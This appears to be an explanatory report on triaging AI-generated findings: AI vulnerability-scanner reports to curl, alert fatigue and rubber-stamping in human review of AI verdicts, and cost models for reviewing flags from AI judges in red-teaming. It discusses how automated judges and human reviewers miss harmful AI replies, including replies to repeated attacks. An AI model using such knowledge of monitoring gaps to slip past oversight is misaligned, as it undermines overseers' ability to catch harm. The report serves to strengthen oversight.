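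In a test, MDASH found all 21 flaws planted in a private practice driver and raised no false alarms. On older versions of two Windows components, it rediscovered 96% of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. It also helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 new Windows vulnerabilities, four of them critical, which the company announced in May 2026.

These results are impressive, but they mostly measure recall. Only the practice driver provides a count of false positives, and a system with a true precision of about 87% could still plausibly get 21 findings out of 21 right. Flaws are also much more common in a small driver with 21 planted ones than in code that experts have been cleaning up for decades, so precision would probably be lower on a program like curl.

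Requiring proof can also lead a team to dismiss real flaws. On CyberGym, a public test in which a system receives a description of a known flaw and has to trigger it, MDASH succeeded in 88.45% of 1,507 cases. It failed in some of the others because its input, though otherwise sound, was in the wrong format for the test. It is therefore better to keep unproved findings in a separate queue than to dismiss them all.

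Microsoft has a strong incentive to filter well because its own engineers have to deal with whatever MDASH reports. People who scan someone else's code have less reason to be careful.

### Is assessment now the scarce resource?

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who once led the security team for the Go programming language, thinks that maintainers may no longer have a duty to answer every report. They used to owe reporters a prompt reply because reporters offered insights that few people could have had and kept them private until a fix was ready. Now anyone, including maintainers and attackers, can get similar insights from a language model. The scarce skill is telling which findings are real, and Valsorda argues that outsiders can't help with that unless the maintainers already trust them.

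The evidence mostly supports the first part of this argument. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. Because Contrast Security sells security products and its example assumes that every finding gets a full review, the ratio is more an illustration than a measurement. But it fits curl's experience, where one e-mail containing 45 findings kept the team busy for days.

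Discovery still matters. The Mythos scan in May reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, which several other AI tools had already examined. The serious flaw that Anthropic's researcher reported in September was a memory-safety error. If the flaw was already in the code in May, even a very strong model had missed it, and the later discovery was very valuable.

The September report also weakens the claim that outsiders can't help with assessment. It included a complete, reproducible environment where the team could watch the attack work. The team may have read it more quickly because it came from Anthropic, but running a reproducer doesn't require trusting the reporter. Still, a reproducer doesn't prove that a finding is a vulnerability. The 45 findings from the OSS Scanner also came with reproducers, and curl considered most of them not to be vulnerabilities.

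Valsorda adds that attackers probably face the same bottleneck. Their task seems easier in one respect, because they need only one flaw that works and can discard every candidate that fails a quick test. A maintainer who does the same may discard a flaw that someone else later exploits.

### Can the finder pay for the checking?

The people who receive reports currently do most of the work of checking them. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) observes that a contributor may get the credit while the maintainer gets the burden. Many reporters couldn't share the work. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that many now lack the knowledge to answer follow-up questions. He estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, and says that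 some now get hundreds at once.

Stenberg's advice would shift some of the work from maintainers back to reporters. He asks reporters for a short opening paragraph written by a human, a reproducer, the affected versions and, if possible, a patch. Without a reproducer, the maintainers have to write one themselves. Asking for one is more reasonable than it used to be, because an AI tool can now often produce it after "a prompt or two".

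The Eclipse Foundation's *vulnerability report dead long live prompt* proposes that finders also hand over the prompt they used and the conditions under which the AI ran. This could help a maintainer see whether the AI tested its conclusion. But a prompt is weaker evidence than a reproducer, since running it again takes the maintainer time and may produce a different answer.

In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Michael Catanzaro (2026) warns against asking too much of people who report flaws. He works on GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, where some maintainers have banned AI-written reports. He thinks most such reports are now good, though wordy and often exaggerated. He argues that reporting a flaw is a favour, and that someone who has found 100 won't spend months rewriting the reports by hand. They are more likely to move on to another project or publish the flaws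 elsewhere.

His objection is persuasive for rewriting but much less so for reproducers. Catanzaro himself says that fabricated crash records are not uncommon, and running a reproducer is the best protection against them. A sensible compromise would be to accept AI-written text but check reports with a working reproducer first. Reports without one could wait, unless the harm they describe would be severe.

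Finders can't do all the checking, because some of it depends on the receiver's own rules. A scanner can prove that curl misbehaves under a strange combination of settings, but only curl's team can decide whether that counts as a vulnerability. The team can reduce this work by publishing its rules and past decisions, so that finders can apply them before reporting. That might have prevented the three Mythos findings about limitations that the documentation already covered.

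A company that red-teams its own AI system is in a better position than curl. The finder is usually a program the company controls, so the company can require a reproducer, a saved copy of the test environment and a check against the written rules without the risk of losing an impatient volunteer.

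## How well do people judge a long stream of alerts?

Even if a company makes its scanner attach a reproducer to every finding, people still have to read the findings that software can't settle. People also supplied the labels used to calculate most of the precision figures for automated judges. Much of the evidence on how well people do this kind of work comes from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Their tools raise alerts all day, and analysts decide which to dismiss and which to investigate.

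### What "99% false positives" means

People who face too many alerts, most of them false, may start to skip or misjudge them, which is usually called alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines a team as having alert fatigue if any of three measures exceeds what its organisation can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the rate of false positives, or the decline in the quality of analysts' decisions.

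For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. Fourteen survey respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title comes from one interview, in which a lead analyst said that 99% of the team's alarms were false but that "we still have to look at them".

When the researchers asked what counted as false, analysts described two kinds of alarm. A false alarm occurs without a security event. A benign trigger is a correct alarm about something harmless. For example, a rule may detect an outdated version of Java at a company that knowingly runs old versions. The researchers concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers and that the figure is a poor measure of how well the tools work.

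The distinction is useful to red teams because the two problems have different solutions. If an agent e-mails a document to an outside auditor with the finance director's permission, a judge that flags the e-mail correctly detects that the document left the company. Training the judge to recognise leaks better would not remove the flag, but telling it who has permission might.

The 99% was one person's estimate, and the researchers recruited participants through senior managers they could reach, not at random. In a later study, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead analysed 115 million network alerts that one SOC received over four years. About 49% were benign triggers, and only 0.01% corresponded to true attacks. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026), that SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day,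 so between two and 13 a day corresponded to true attacks.

### How many alerts people can read

Few SOCs ask people to read anywhere near 134,000 alerts a day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation gets about 100 a day and the largest close to 1,000, though other reported volumes exceed 10,000 and no standard benchmark exists. In the SOC that *SherAgent* (2026) studied in December 2025, software filtered thousands of raw alerts a day and merged duplicates, leaving hundreds. Analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each serious one. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, a day's work for more than nine people. The median organisation's 100 would take 25 hours, a day's work for about three.

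Figures for how many alerts go unread come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, puts the average at 28%, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), a paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace, says that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. Both figures could be too high, but the arithmetic above makes it plausible that some teams leave many alerts unread.

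### Rare targets are easier to miss

People would miss some real findings even if they read every alert, because they overlook more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists have studied this by asking people to find a target in a cluttered picture, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005) in which people missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

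Training doesn't remove the problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it also affects radiologists and airport security officers, and that habit can be part of the cause. After many pictures without a target, people answer "nothing" more quickly, sometimes before they have found a target that is there. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the pictures. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

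These percentages may not apply to red teaming, because searching a picture takes seconds while reading a long trajectory takes minutes. If the effect applies, reviewers' work gets harder as the tested system gets safer, because fewer of the judge's flags are real.

Harm is even rarer among the tests that a judge has marked harmless. A team that reads a random sample of those tests to find the judge's misses is doing the kind of search that people do worst. If its readers overlook 30% of the harms in the sample, the team will overestimate the judge's recall.

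### False alarms teach people to ignore true ones

Analysts also learn which alerts to distrust. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes ignoring a class of alerts as rational when ordinary local activity explains them. If 99 of the last 100 alerts of one kind were harmless, ignoring the next saves 15 minutes and is probably right. The paper also cites studies of hospitals, where between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms were invalid.

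Alahmadi and colleagues describe how this may have harmed the American retailer Target in 2013. Attackers had installed software to steal customers' card details, and a new $1.6 million detection tool caught it. Analysts in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. The researchers say most SOCs avoid such automatic actions because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

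Interviews and incidents like this one make it plausible that people lose trust in alerts, but they don't show how quickly this happens or how many true alerts people miss as a result.

### People lean on a verdict they have already seen

The effect of a machine's verdict is easier to measure, because an experimenter can show it to some people and hide it from others. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this for Microsoft with 167 professional security analysts, who each sorted 25 e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdict and a short explanation. Another got the e-mails in the order the agent had chosen, without knowing that an AI was involved. The control group got them in random order with no AI.

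The agent had made no mistakes on these e-mails, so Bono added two false verdicts to each analyst's queue, labeling one malicious e-mail "not malicious" and one harmless e-mail "malicious". The table compares analysts who saw the verdicts with the control group, who judged the same kinds of e-mail unaided.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Verdict shown | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
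| "Malicious", wrong | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. A "not malicious" verdict made analysts much less likely to raise a false alarm but also much more likely to miss a real threat. Some of this trust was reasonable, since Bono had told them that about 95% of such verdicts were correct. Each analyst saw only one e-mail of the last kind, so the 46% is about 26 of 56 people and the 17% is about nine of 52.

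Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, and the second row supports this. But that row also shows that roughly half the analysts called a harmless e-mail malicious, whether or not an AI had labelled it that way. The scoring encouraged caution, since correctly identifying a malicious e-mail earned four points and correctly identifying a harmless one earned one. Even so, a red team should not assume that human review eliminates false flags.

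People who rate AI-written text seem to behave similarly. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before giving their own tended to conform to it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. It calls this the "rubber-stamp effect" and warns that checking can turn into passive agreement as raters tire. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) adds that if developers train or calibrate a judge on those labels, the judge's errors compound. Labels that people gave after seeing the judge's verdict are therefore poor evidence of its precision.

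### A true alert that people dismissed

In March 2023, the security product SentinelOne began warning customers of 3CX, which makes software for office telephone calls, about the company's desktop app. SentinelOne had detected suspicious behaviour, including an attempt to inject code into other programs. According to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*, customers were asking about the warnings on 3CX's forum by 22 March.

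Many customers decided that the warnings were false because 3CX had signed and distributed the app. They added exceptions so that their security software would ignore it. ReversingLabs reports that some managed security providers did the same.

3CX also dismissed the alert. Its chief executive, Nick Galea, said the company had uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a website that scans a file with many anti-malware programs at once. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes him as saying that, because VirusTotal found no problem, "we considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive". He said false positives were not unusual for such apps. The company checked again a few days later and got the same result.

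On 28 March, a 3CX support worker joined the forum discussion and told customers to contact SentinelOne. One customer replied that 3CX should do this itself, but the support worker said there were too many antivirus companies to call them all. The next day the security firm CrowdStrike gave 3CX full details of an attack, and 3CX began telling customers to uninstall the app.

The app did contain malicious code. MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* traces it to an employee who had downloaded an infected copy of old trading software. This let the attackers into 3CX's network, where they altered the systems that build the app. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, but only some systems were affected. The attackers then concentrated on defence and cryptocurrency firms. 3CX said at the time that the files had stayed dormant on the vast majority of machines.

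3CX did look for more evidence, so its dismissal was not simply careless. But SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did when it ran, whereas 3CX scanned the file. Dozens of scanners can all fail to recognise a new piece of malware, just as a panel of judges reading the same incomplete transcript can all miss the same problem, so repeating the scan repeated the error. Asking SentinelOne what it had seen, or watching the app run on an isolated computer, would have been a better test. Nobody at 3CX seems to have been responsible for arranging either that week.

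The exceptions could also have stayed in force after the incident. Dhananjeyan and U studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers had added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times, and an estimated 87% were still in force after three years. By choosing the right filename, an attacker with no special privileges could exploit 64% of the exceptions that named a program's location. Each exception may have been sensible at first, but nobody was later responsible for removing it.

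### How far human judgments agree

A second reader may not reliably correct the first reader's mistakes. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) reports a small study with four analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company. The analysts agreed no better than chance on an ordinary queue of alerts (a kappa of −0.02), and the share of their escalations that matched the company's earlier threat verdicts ranged from 14% to 80%.

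Those earlier verdicts may not have been independent human judgments either. The alert system's category for each alert predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The categories may be excellent, or the analysts may have mostly followed them. The 0.995 score needs checking, since the paper also reports a score of only 0.798 for a model that used this category along with six other facts.

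People can also be right for the wrong reasons. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases made from real alarms there. The analysts had to decide whether each case was a true security problem and explain why. They decided correctly 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who explained well. A wrong explanation matters even when the verdict is right, because the team may use it to write an exception or a new instruction for the automated judge.

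People with a clear written standard agree much better on whether an AI's answer is harmful. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models help with research misconduct, three people labeled 1,000 answers using the same rules as the AI judges. The paper reports strong agreement among the three. GPT-5.5 matched their majority verdict on 90.8% of the answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. Agreement was lowest on covertly framed requests, both among people and between people and judges.

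The two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of a larger set, more often than either agreed with people. This could mean that the human majority was sometimes wrong or that the judges shared some mistakes. The relabelling in FAR.AI's audit suggests that at least some disagreements come from human error.

A few labelling errors can badly distort an audit when harm is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 answers are harmful, and a labeller marks all ten correctly but also marks 2% of the harmless answers as harmful. The labels would show about 30 harmful answers, 20 of them false. A perfect judge would flag only the ten real ones, and the audit would report its recall as 33%.

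Human review also can't recover anything the judge missed, so it can only reduce the share of harms that the whole process catches. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this effect in a detection system whose analysts recognise 90% of real attacks. As the share of alerts that analysts review rises from 12% to 100%, false alarms fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection falls from 97.1% to 88.5%. These figures come from the model, not from observations of analysts. A team that knows roughly how often its reviewers err can consider that error rate when deciding which findings to send them.

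### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Grouping and ranking have the most direct effect on workload. Ghifiardi and Rachman found that 74,909 alerts shared only 503 combinations of seven basic features, or about 149 alerts per combination. But the features included basics such as the alert's category and the time of day, so two alerts with the same combination could have different causes. A red team that groups flags by attack and type of response should still read several from each group before dismissing it.

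*Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of deciding which alerts to read first. Its method ranks an alert higher if it is severe or rare, if it doesn't recur at regular intervals, or if many alerts, especially of different kinds, affect the same computer or user within a short time. Across eight sets of alerts, the chance that a true alert ranked above a false one averaged 92%, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. Most of the sets came from test environments, and the study didn't measure whether analysts using the ranking became less tired or more accurate.

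**Hiding the judge's verdict** until reviewers have recorded their own should make them less likely to rubber-stamp it. Bono's figures suggest that if an agent wrongly calls 20 malicious e-mails harmless, analysts who see that verdict would catch about 11 of them, compared with about 17 for analysts who don't. However, the analysts without AI also raised two and a half times as many false alarms on ordinary harmless e-mails as those with it. Hiding verdicts therefore makes most sense in the samples a team uses to measure its judge, where independent labels are essential.

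**Planted test cases** are known harms that a team adds to the queue. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends rewarding raters who catch planted errors in a model's verdicts. Search experiments give weaker support for the idea that planted cases make people more accurate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did no better than having two people screen each image, although *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents planted targets as a way to reduce misses.

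Planted cases are worth using because they measure how much reviewers miss, which is otherwise hard to know. A small number of cases gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 has a measured recall of 70%, but their true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

**Second readers** help if they make different mistakes from the first. If two people each miss 30% of harms independently, only 9% of harms will get past both. But the same long run of harmless cases can dull both readers' attention, and the second may defer to the first, so it is better to give them the cases in a different order and hide the first reader's answer from the second. False alarms will rise if either reader's flag is enough to keep a finding open.

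Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which is closer to rewarding every case equally.

**Limits on workload** are sensible but poorly tested. None of these experiments compared reviewers with and without a daily limit. The results on wandering attention suggest that shorter sessions would help, and curl's maintainers felt better after a month without reports, but neither shows how many findings a person can judge well in a day. A team could find out by checking whether its reviewers catch fewer planted cases late in a shift.

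### Does an AI assistant help the analyst?

Bono's trial is also the best test here of AI assistance. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from shortening the queue, and the other 17% came from the agent's verdicts and explanations. The calculation assumes that analysts read only the e-mails the agent flags as malicious and that software closes the rest, which is how Microsoft's product works.

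The 6.5-fold gain applies to an agent that makes no mistakes. When the agent caught 80% of malicious e-mails and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct, the gain was about fivefold, or threefold if malicious e-mails were also more common. Average recall was then 70% with the agent and 79% without. The difference was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for experience, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. It also used only 11 different malicious e-mails, and the company that ran it sells the agent.

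Bono argues that people should not review the e-mails an agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with the agent. This argument holds only if the reviewers can see the agent's verdict. A team could instead give them a random sample of cleared e-mails with the verdict removed, to estimate how many threats the agent was clearing by mistake.

Many analysts already use AI without any such arrangement. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 79% of respondents said they used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a long-running study in a working SOC, where analysts used language models mainly to gather context and make sense of an alert, and made the final decision themselves. That study recommends showing analysts evidence instead of recommendations. For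 the group e-mail, the assistant would show the member list with the outside addresses marked and let the reviewer decide whether the document should have gone to them.

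## When is a doubtful finding worth a person's time?

An assistant that fetches the membership list saves the reviewer some searching, but someone still has to read the finding. A team with hundreds of flags must choose which ones to read. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether a patient's symptoms justify a test. In both cases, the usual method is to weigh the burden of checking against the likely benefit.

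### The cost of looking and the cost of not looking

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle: work out the expected cost of each option from the probabilities, and take the cheapest. For a doubtful finding, the options are to dismiss it unread or to have a person review it. The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the chance that the harm is real
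- h, the chance that a reviewer recognises the harm if it is real
- L, the loss that the company avoids by catching a real harm, after paying for the fix
- r, the cost of the review

Dismissing the finding costs p × L on average. Reviewing it costs r for certain, and the company still suffers the loss if the harm is real and the reviewer fails to see it. The expected cost of review is therefore r + p × (1 − h) × L. This is lower than p × L when

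p × h × L > r

A test on a practice mailbox hurts nobody, so L is the loss the same fault would cause once people relied on the system. The team can take p from the judge's measured precision on similar tests, or from the judge's stated confidence if that has proved reliable.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to content moderation and sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 times the cost of an undetected error. If reviewers never make mistakes, a review is worthwhile only when the AI's verdict is at least 64% likely to be wrong. That threshold may suit a mildly offensive post, but a leaked customer database would cost far more than a review, so a finding about such a leak would be worth reviewing even if the verdict were much less likely to be wrong.

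### A campaign of 10,000 tests

The numbers in this example are assumed. A red team runs 10,000 tests, and real harm occurs in 1% of them. The judge flags 90% of the harmful tests and 5% of the harmless ones. That gives 90 real flags and 495 false ones, or 585 in total, with a precision of 15.4%. The 9,415 unflagged tests include ten harmful ones, about one in 940.

A review costs $50, or half an hour of someone's time at $100 an hour. A reviewer recognises 80% of real harms. The table shows the average saving per review before the $50 cost, and the net result of reviewing everything in each group.

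| Loss avoided (L) | Saved per flag reviewed | Saved per unflagged test reviewed | Net result, all 585 flags | Net result, all 9,415 unflagged tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $62 | $0.42 | +$6,750 | −$466,750 |
| $20,000 | $2,462 | $17 | +$1,410,750 | −$310,750 |
| $100,000 | $12,308 | $85 | +$7,170,750 | +$329,250 |

Flags are worth reading once L exceeds about $406. When L is $500, the gain is small and would disappear if the average review took 40 minutes instead of 30. When L is $20,000, the flags are clearly worth reading even though 85% of them are false.

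Unflagged tests are worth reviewing only if L exceeds about $58,800. At $100,000 it pays to read all of them, although this would take more than 4,700 hours and catch eight harms. That holds only if reviewers keep recognising at least 47% of the harms, which appear in one of every 940 tests, and the search experiments suggest that people do badly when targets are this rare. A team with this much at stake should probably look for a better judge first.

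The cost of a review can vary as much as the loss. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) assumes that a human judgement of an AI's answer costs $5. At that price, unflagged tests would be worth reviewing once L passed about $5,900. But a single report could take curl's security team hours.

The totals in the table also hold only if every real flag reveals a separate fault. But dozens of flags may come from one fault, and once a reviewer has confirmed that fault, reading the remaining flags prevents little further loss. The value of a review therefore depends on what the team has already found.

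### What the simple rule leaves out

Delaying a review reduces how much it can save. If a fault in a released system costs $1,000 a day and the company will replace the system in 20 days, a review today could save $20,000, but one in ten days could save only $10,000. Before release, the fault hurts nobody, but the review may delay the launch, and that delay also costs money.

**Wrongly confirmed findings** cost money too, because the company then fixes something that wasn't broken, perhaps by blocking a useful feature. Medicine has a standard way to count this. *The threshold model revisited* describes a model by Pauker and Kassirer that compares treating and not treating, and values each outcome separately for patients who have the disease and patients who don't. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a harmless finding with probability w, and the needless fix costs F, the rule for triage becomes

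p × h × L − (1 − p) × w × F > r

Suppose reviewers wrongly confirm 10% of harmless flags and each needless fix costs $2,000. These errors add about $169 to the expected cost of reviewing each flag in the example, and raise the minimum loss that justifies a review from $406 to about $1,780. If reviewers were wrong about half of the harmless flags, as Bono's analysts were about harmless e-mails, that minimum would rise to about $7,300.

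Some losses, such as a patient's privacy or a life, are not measured in money. Doctors often avoid pricing these by counting in quality-adjusted life years, which combine how long people live with how well. *Rational decision making in medicine* gives these years as an example of what a rational choice might maximise. Red teams have no equivalent unit for a leaked diagnosis.

They can instead calculate how many hours of work catch one harm. In the example, reading the flags takes about four hours per harm caught, while reading the unflagged tests takes about 588. An owner may be able to say whether preventing one leak of medical records is worth 588 hours without putting a price on the leak.

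### When a longer queue catches less

The example keeps h at 80% no matter how many findings people read. But h may well fall as the queue grows, because reviewers tire and lose trust in a queue full of false alarms. If the 585 flags reduced h to 50%, reviewers would catch 45 harms instead of 72.

Suppose the team switches to a stricter judge with a recall of 70% that flags only 1% of harmless tests. It raises 169 flags, of which 70 are real. If h stays at 80% with this shorter queue, reviewers catch 56 harms. The stricter judge misses 20 more harms than the first one, but reviewers catch 11 more and do less than a third of the reading.

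The result depends on how far h falls in the long queue. If reviewers there still recognised more than 62% of the real harms, they would catch more than the 56 caught in the short queue. If h stayed at 80% in both queues, the long one would catch 16 more harms for an extra $20,800 of reviewing, far less than those harms would cost at $20,000 each. A team should therefore measure h with planted cases before it accepts lower recall.

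If the stricter judge's 169 flags are all among the original 585, the team may not have to choose between the two sets. It can read the 169 first and give the other 416 to different people, or to the same people on another day. Twenty of the 416 are real. If L is $20,000, each review in this second queue would save about $480 on average, even with h at 50%.

### Which findings come first when time runs out

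Under the rule, the team should read every finding that would save more than $50, but it may have only enough reviewers to read a hundred. Reading one finding then means leaving another unread and losing what that review would have saved. The team should therefore rank findings by p × h × L divided by the time each takes to review.

Ranking by expected loss can give a very different order from ranking by probability. Checking a flag with a 90% chance of revealing an embarrassing but harmless reply might avoid an expected loss of $100. The group e-mail might have only a 10% chance of involving an outsider, but it should come first if the document is worth $50,000 to a competitor.

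Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong by design. One queue ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other multiplied that likelihood by the impact of the error and by how easily the available evidence would allow a correction. Reviewers could check 144 answers. Nearly all of the top 144 in each queue were wrong, but a fixed procedure could repair about 43 of them in the first queue and about 102 in the second.

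Despite the improvement, the second queue left more serious error unreviewed overall, by the paper's severity scores. It left unread every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence, because such errors were hard to correct. The test also used artificial errors and no human reviewers. A red team that copied this ranking without changes might never read a severe finding that lacked an obvious fix. The team should count withdrawing a feature or delaying a release as a way of avoiding the loss, so that a fault doesn't drop down the list just because nobody knows how to fix it.

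Ranking by savings per hour can also waste time when reviews are long. Suppose eight hours are left. Finding A takes five hours to review and would save $6,000. Findings B and C each take four hours and would each save $4,000. A has the highest savings per hour, but reviewing it leaves too little time for B or C. Reviewing B and C instead would save $8,000. Park and colleagues note that this is a version of the knapsack problem, the problem of fitting the most valuable set of objects into a bag. For short reviews of similar length, the simple ranking is usually good enough.

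The length of the queue also changes from day to day. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. They argue against sending posts to people whenever a harm score falls between two fixed cut-offs, because this would create a backlog on busy days and leave reviewers with time on quiet days for posts that the cut-offs had excluded.

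Their alternative estimates the expected loss from relying on the AI's decision about a post for as long as the post is visible. It compares this loss with the congestion one more review would add, based on the number of similar posts waiting. As the queue grows, a post needs a larger expected loss to join it. In simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. The model assumes that reviewers always discover the truth and never tire, so it probably understates the damage from a long queue.

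### Paying for one more check

The team can gather more evidence before deciding whether to read or dismiss a finding. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains how Pauker and Kassirer added this option to their model in 1980. In the model, a test is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the higher one, the doctor treats without testing.

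The same two limits exist in triage. In the 10,000-test example, suppose a fault would cost $20,000 if left alone and $2,000 to fix, so catching a real one saves $18,000. If we ignore wrongly confirmed findings, a $50 review pays once the chance of harm exceeds about 0.35%. Above about 35%, making the fix without a review is cheaper on average, because a reviewer would wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real faults. If the fix were much cheaper, such as a prompt asking users to confirm before they e-mail a large group, the team could skip the review at a far lower probability.

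Automated checks fit into the same scheme. Suppose that a program inspects the environment after each of the 585 flagged tests, and that it confirms 90% of the real harms and wrongly confirms 20% of the false alarms. It would split the flags as follows:

| Result of the check | Flags | Real harms | Chance that a flag is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 180 | 81 | 45% |
| Not confirmed | 405 | 9 | 2.2% |

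If L is $500, reading an unconfirmed flag would save less than $9 on average, so the team should dismiss the 405 unconfirmed flags and read only the other 180. This raises its net gain from $6,750 to $23,400 before the cost of the check, so the check is worth buying if it costs less than about $28 a flag.

If L is $20,000, reading an unconfirmed flag would still save about $356, so the team should read all 585 flags whatever the program reports. The check then helps only if it shortens the reviews or reviewers can't get through the whole queue. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient.

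Finding a check accurate enough to change the decision is usually harder than paying for one. *Who Drifted* (2026) puts a short call to a cheap judge at about $0.0002 and one to a strong judge at about $0.0016, so the strong judge could rule on all 585 flags for less than a dollar. Long trajectories cost more. Even at 51 cents a case, the highest price that Setia and colleagues reported for inspecting the environment, checking all the flags would cost about $300, compared with $29,250 for human review.

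### Reading a sample of what the judge dismissed

All these calculations need an estimate of how many harms the judge misses. A team that reads only what the judge flags can't make that estimate, because it sees the judge's false positives but none of its misses.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an extreme case in *Catching One in Five*. The automated quality gate for an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat passed all 100 conversations in one batch. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Several depended on earlier parts of the chat, such as when the agent wouldn't place an order after the customer had confirmed it.

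Reading the conversations also helped explain the misses. In a larger set of 220, the judge had noted suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the company could have seen a defect rate of zero even with a much better judge.

When judges pass most replies, even a low miss rate can leave more harmful replies among those they passed than among those they flagged. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports hand labels for a sample drawn from about four million replies that a small model gave to repeated attacks. Two judges had both passed 3.8 million of these replies, and three of the 96 clearly labelled replies from that group were harmful. This suggests about 119,000 missed harmful replies, roughly four times as many as among all the replies that either judge flagged. The estimate rests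 on only three harmful replies, so the true number could be anywhere from about 40,000 to over 300,000. The labels also counted partial or degraded harmful content as harmful.

Lawyers who search millions of documents for evidence have long sampled the ones they discard unread. They call the share of these discarded documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence.

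That is far too coarse for rare harm. In the 10,000-test example, elusion is 0.1%, so a margin of two percentage points is about 19 times the quantity being measured. A random sample of 385 unflagged tests, another popular size, would contain none of the ten misses about two times in three. If the sample contained none, as many as 73 misses would still be plausible, and the judge's recall could be as low as 55%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of either size may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

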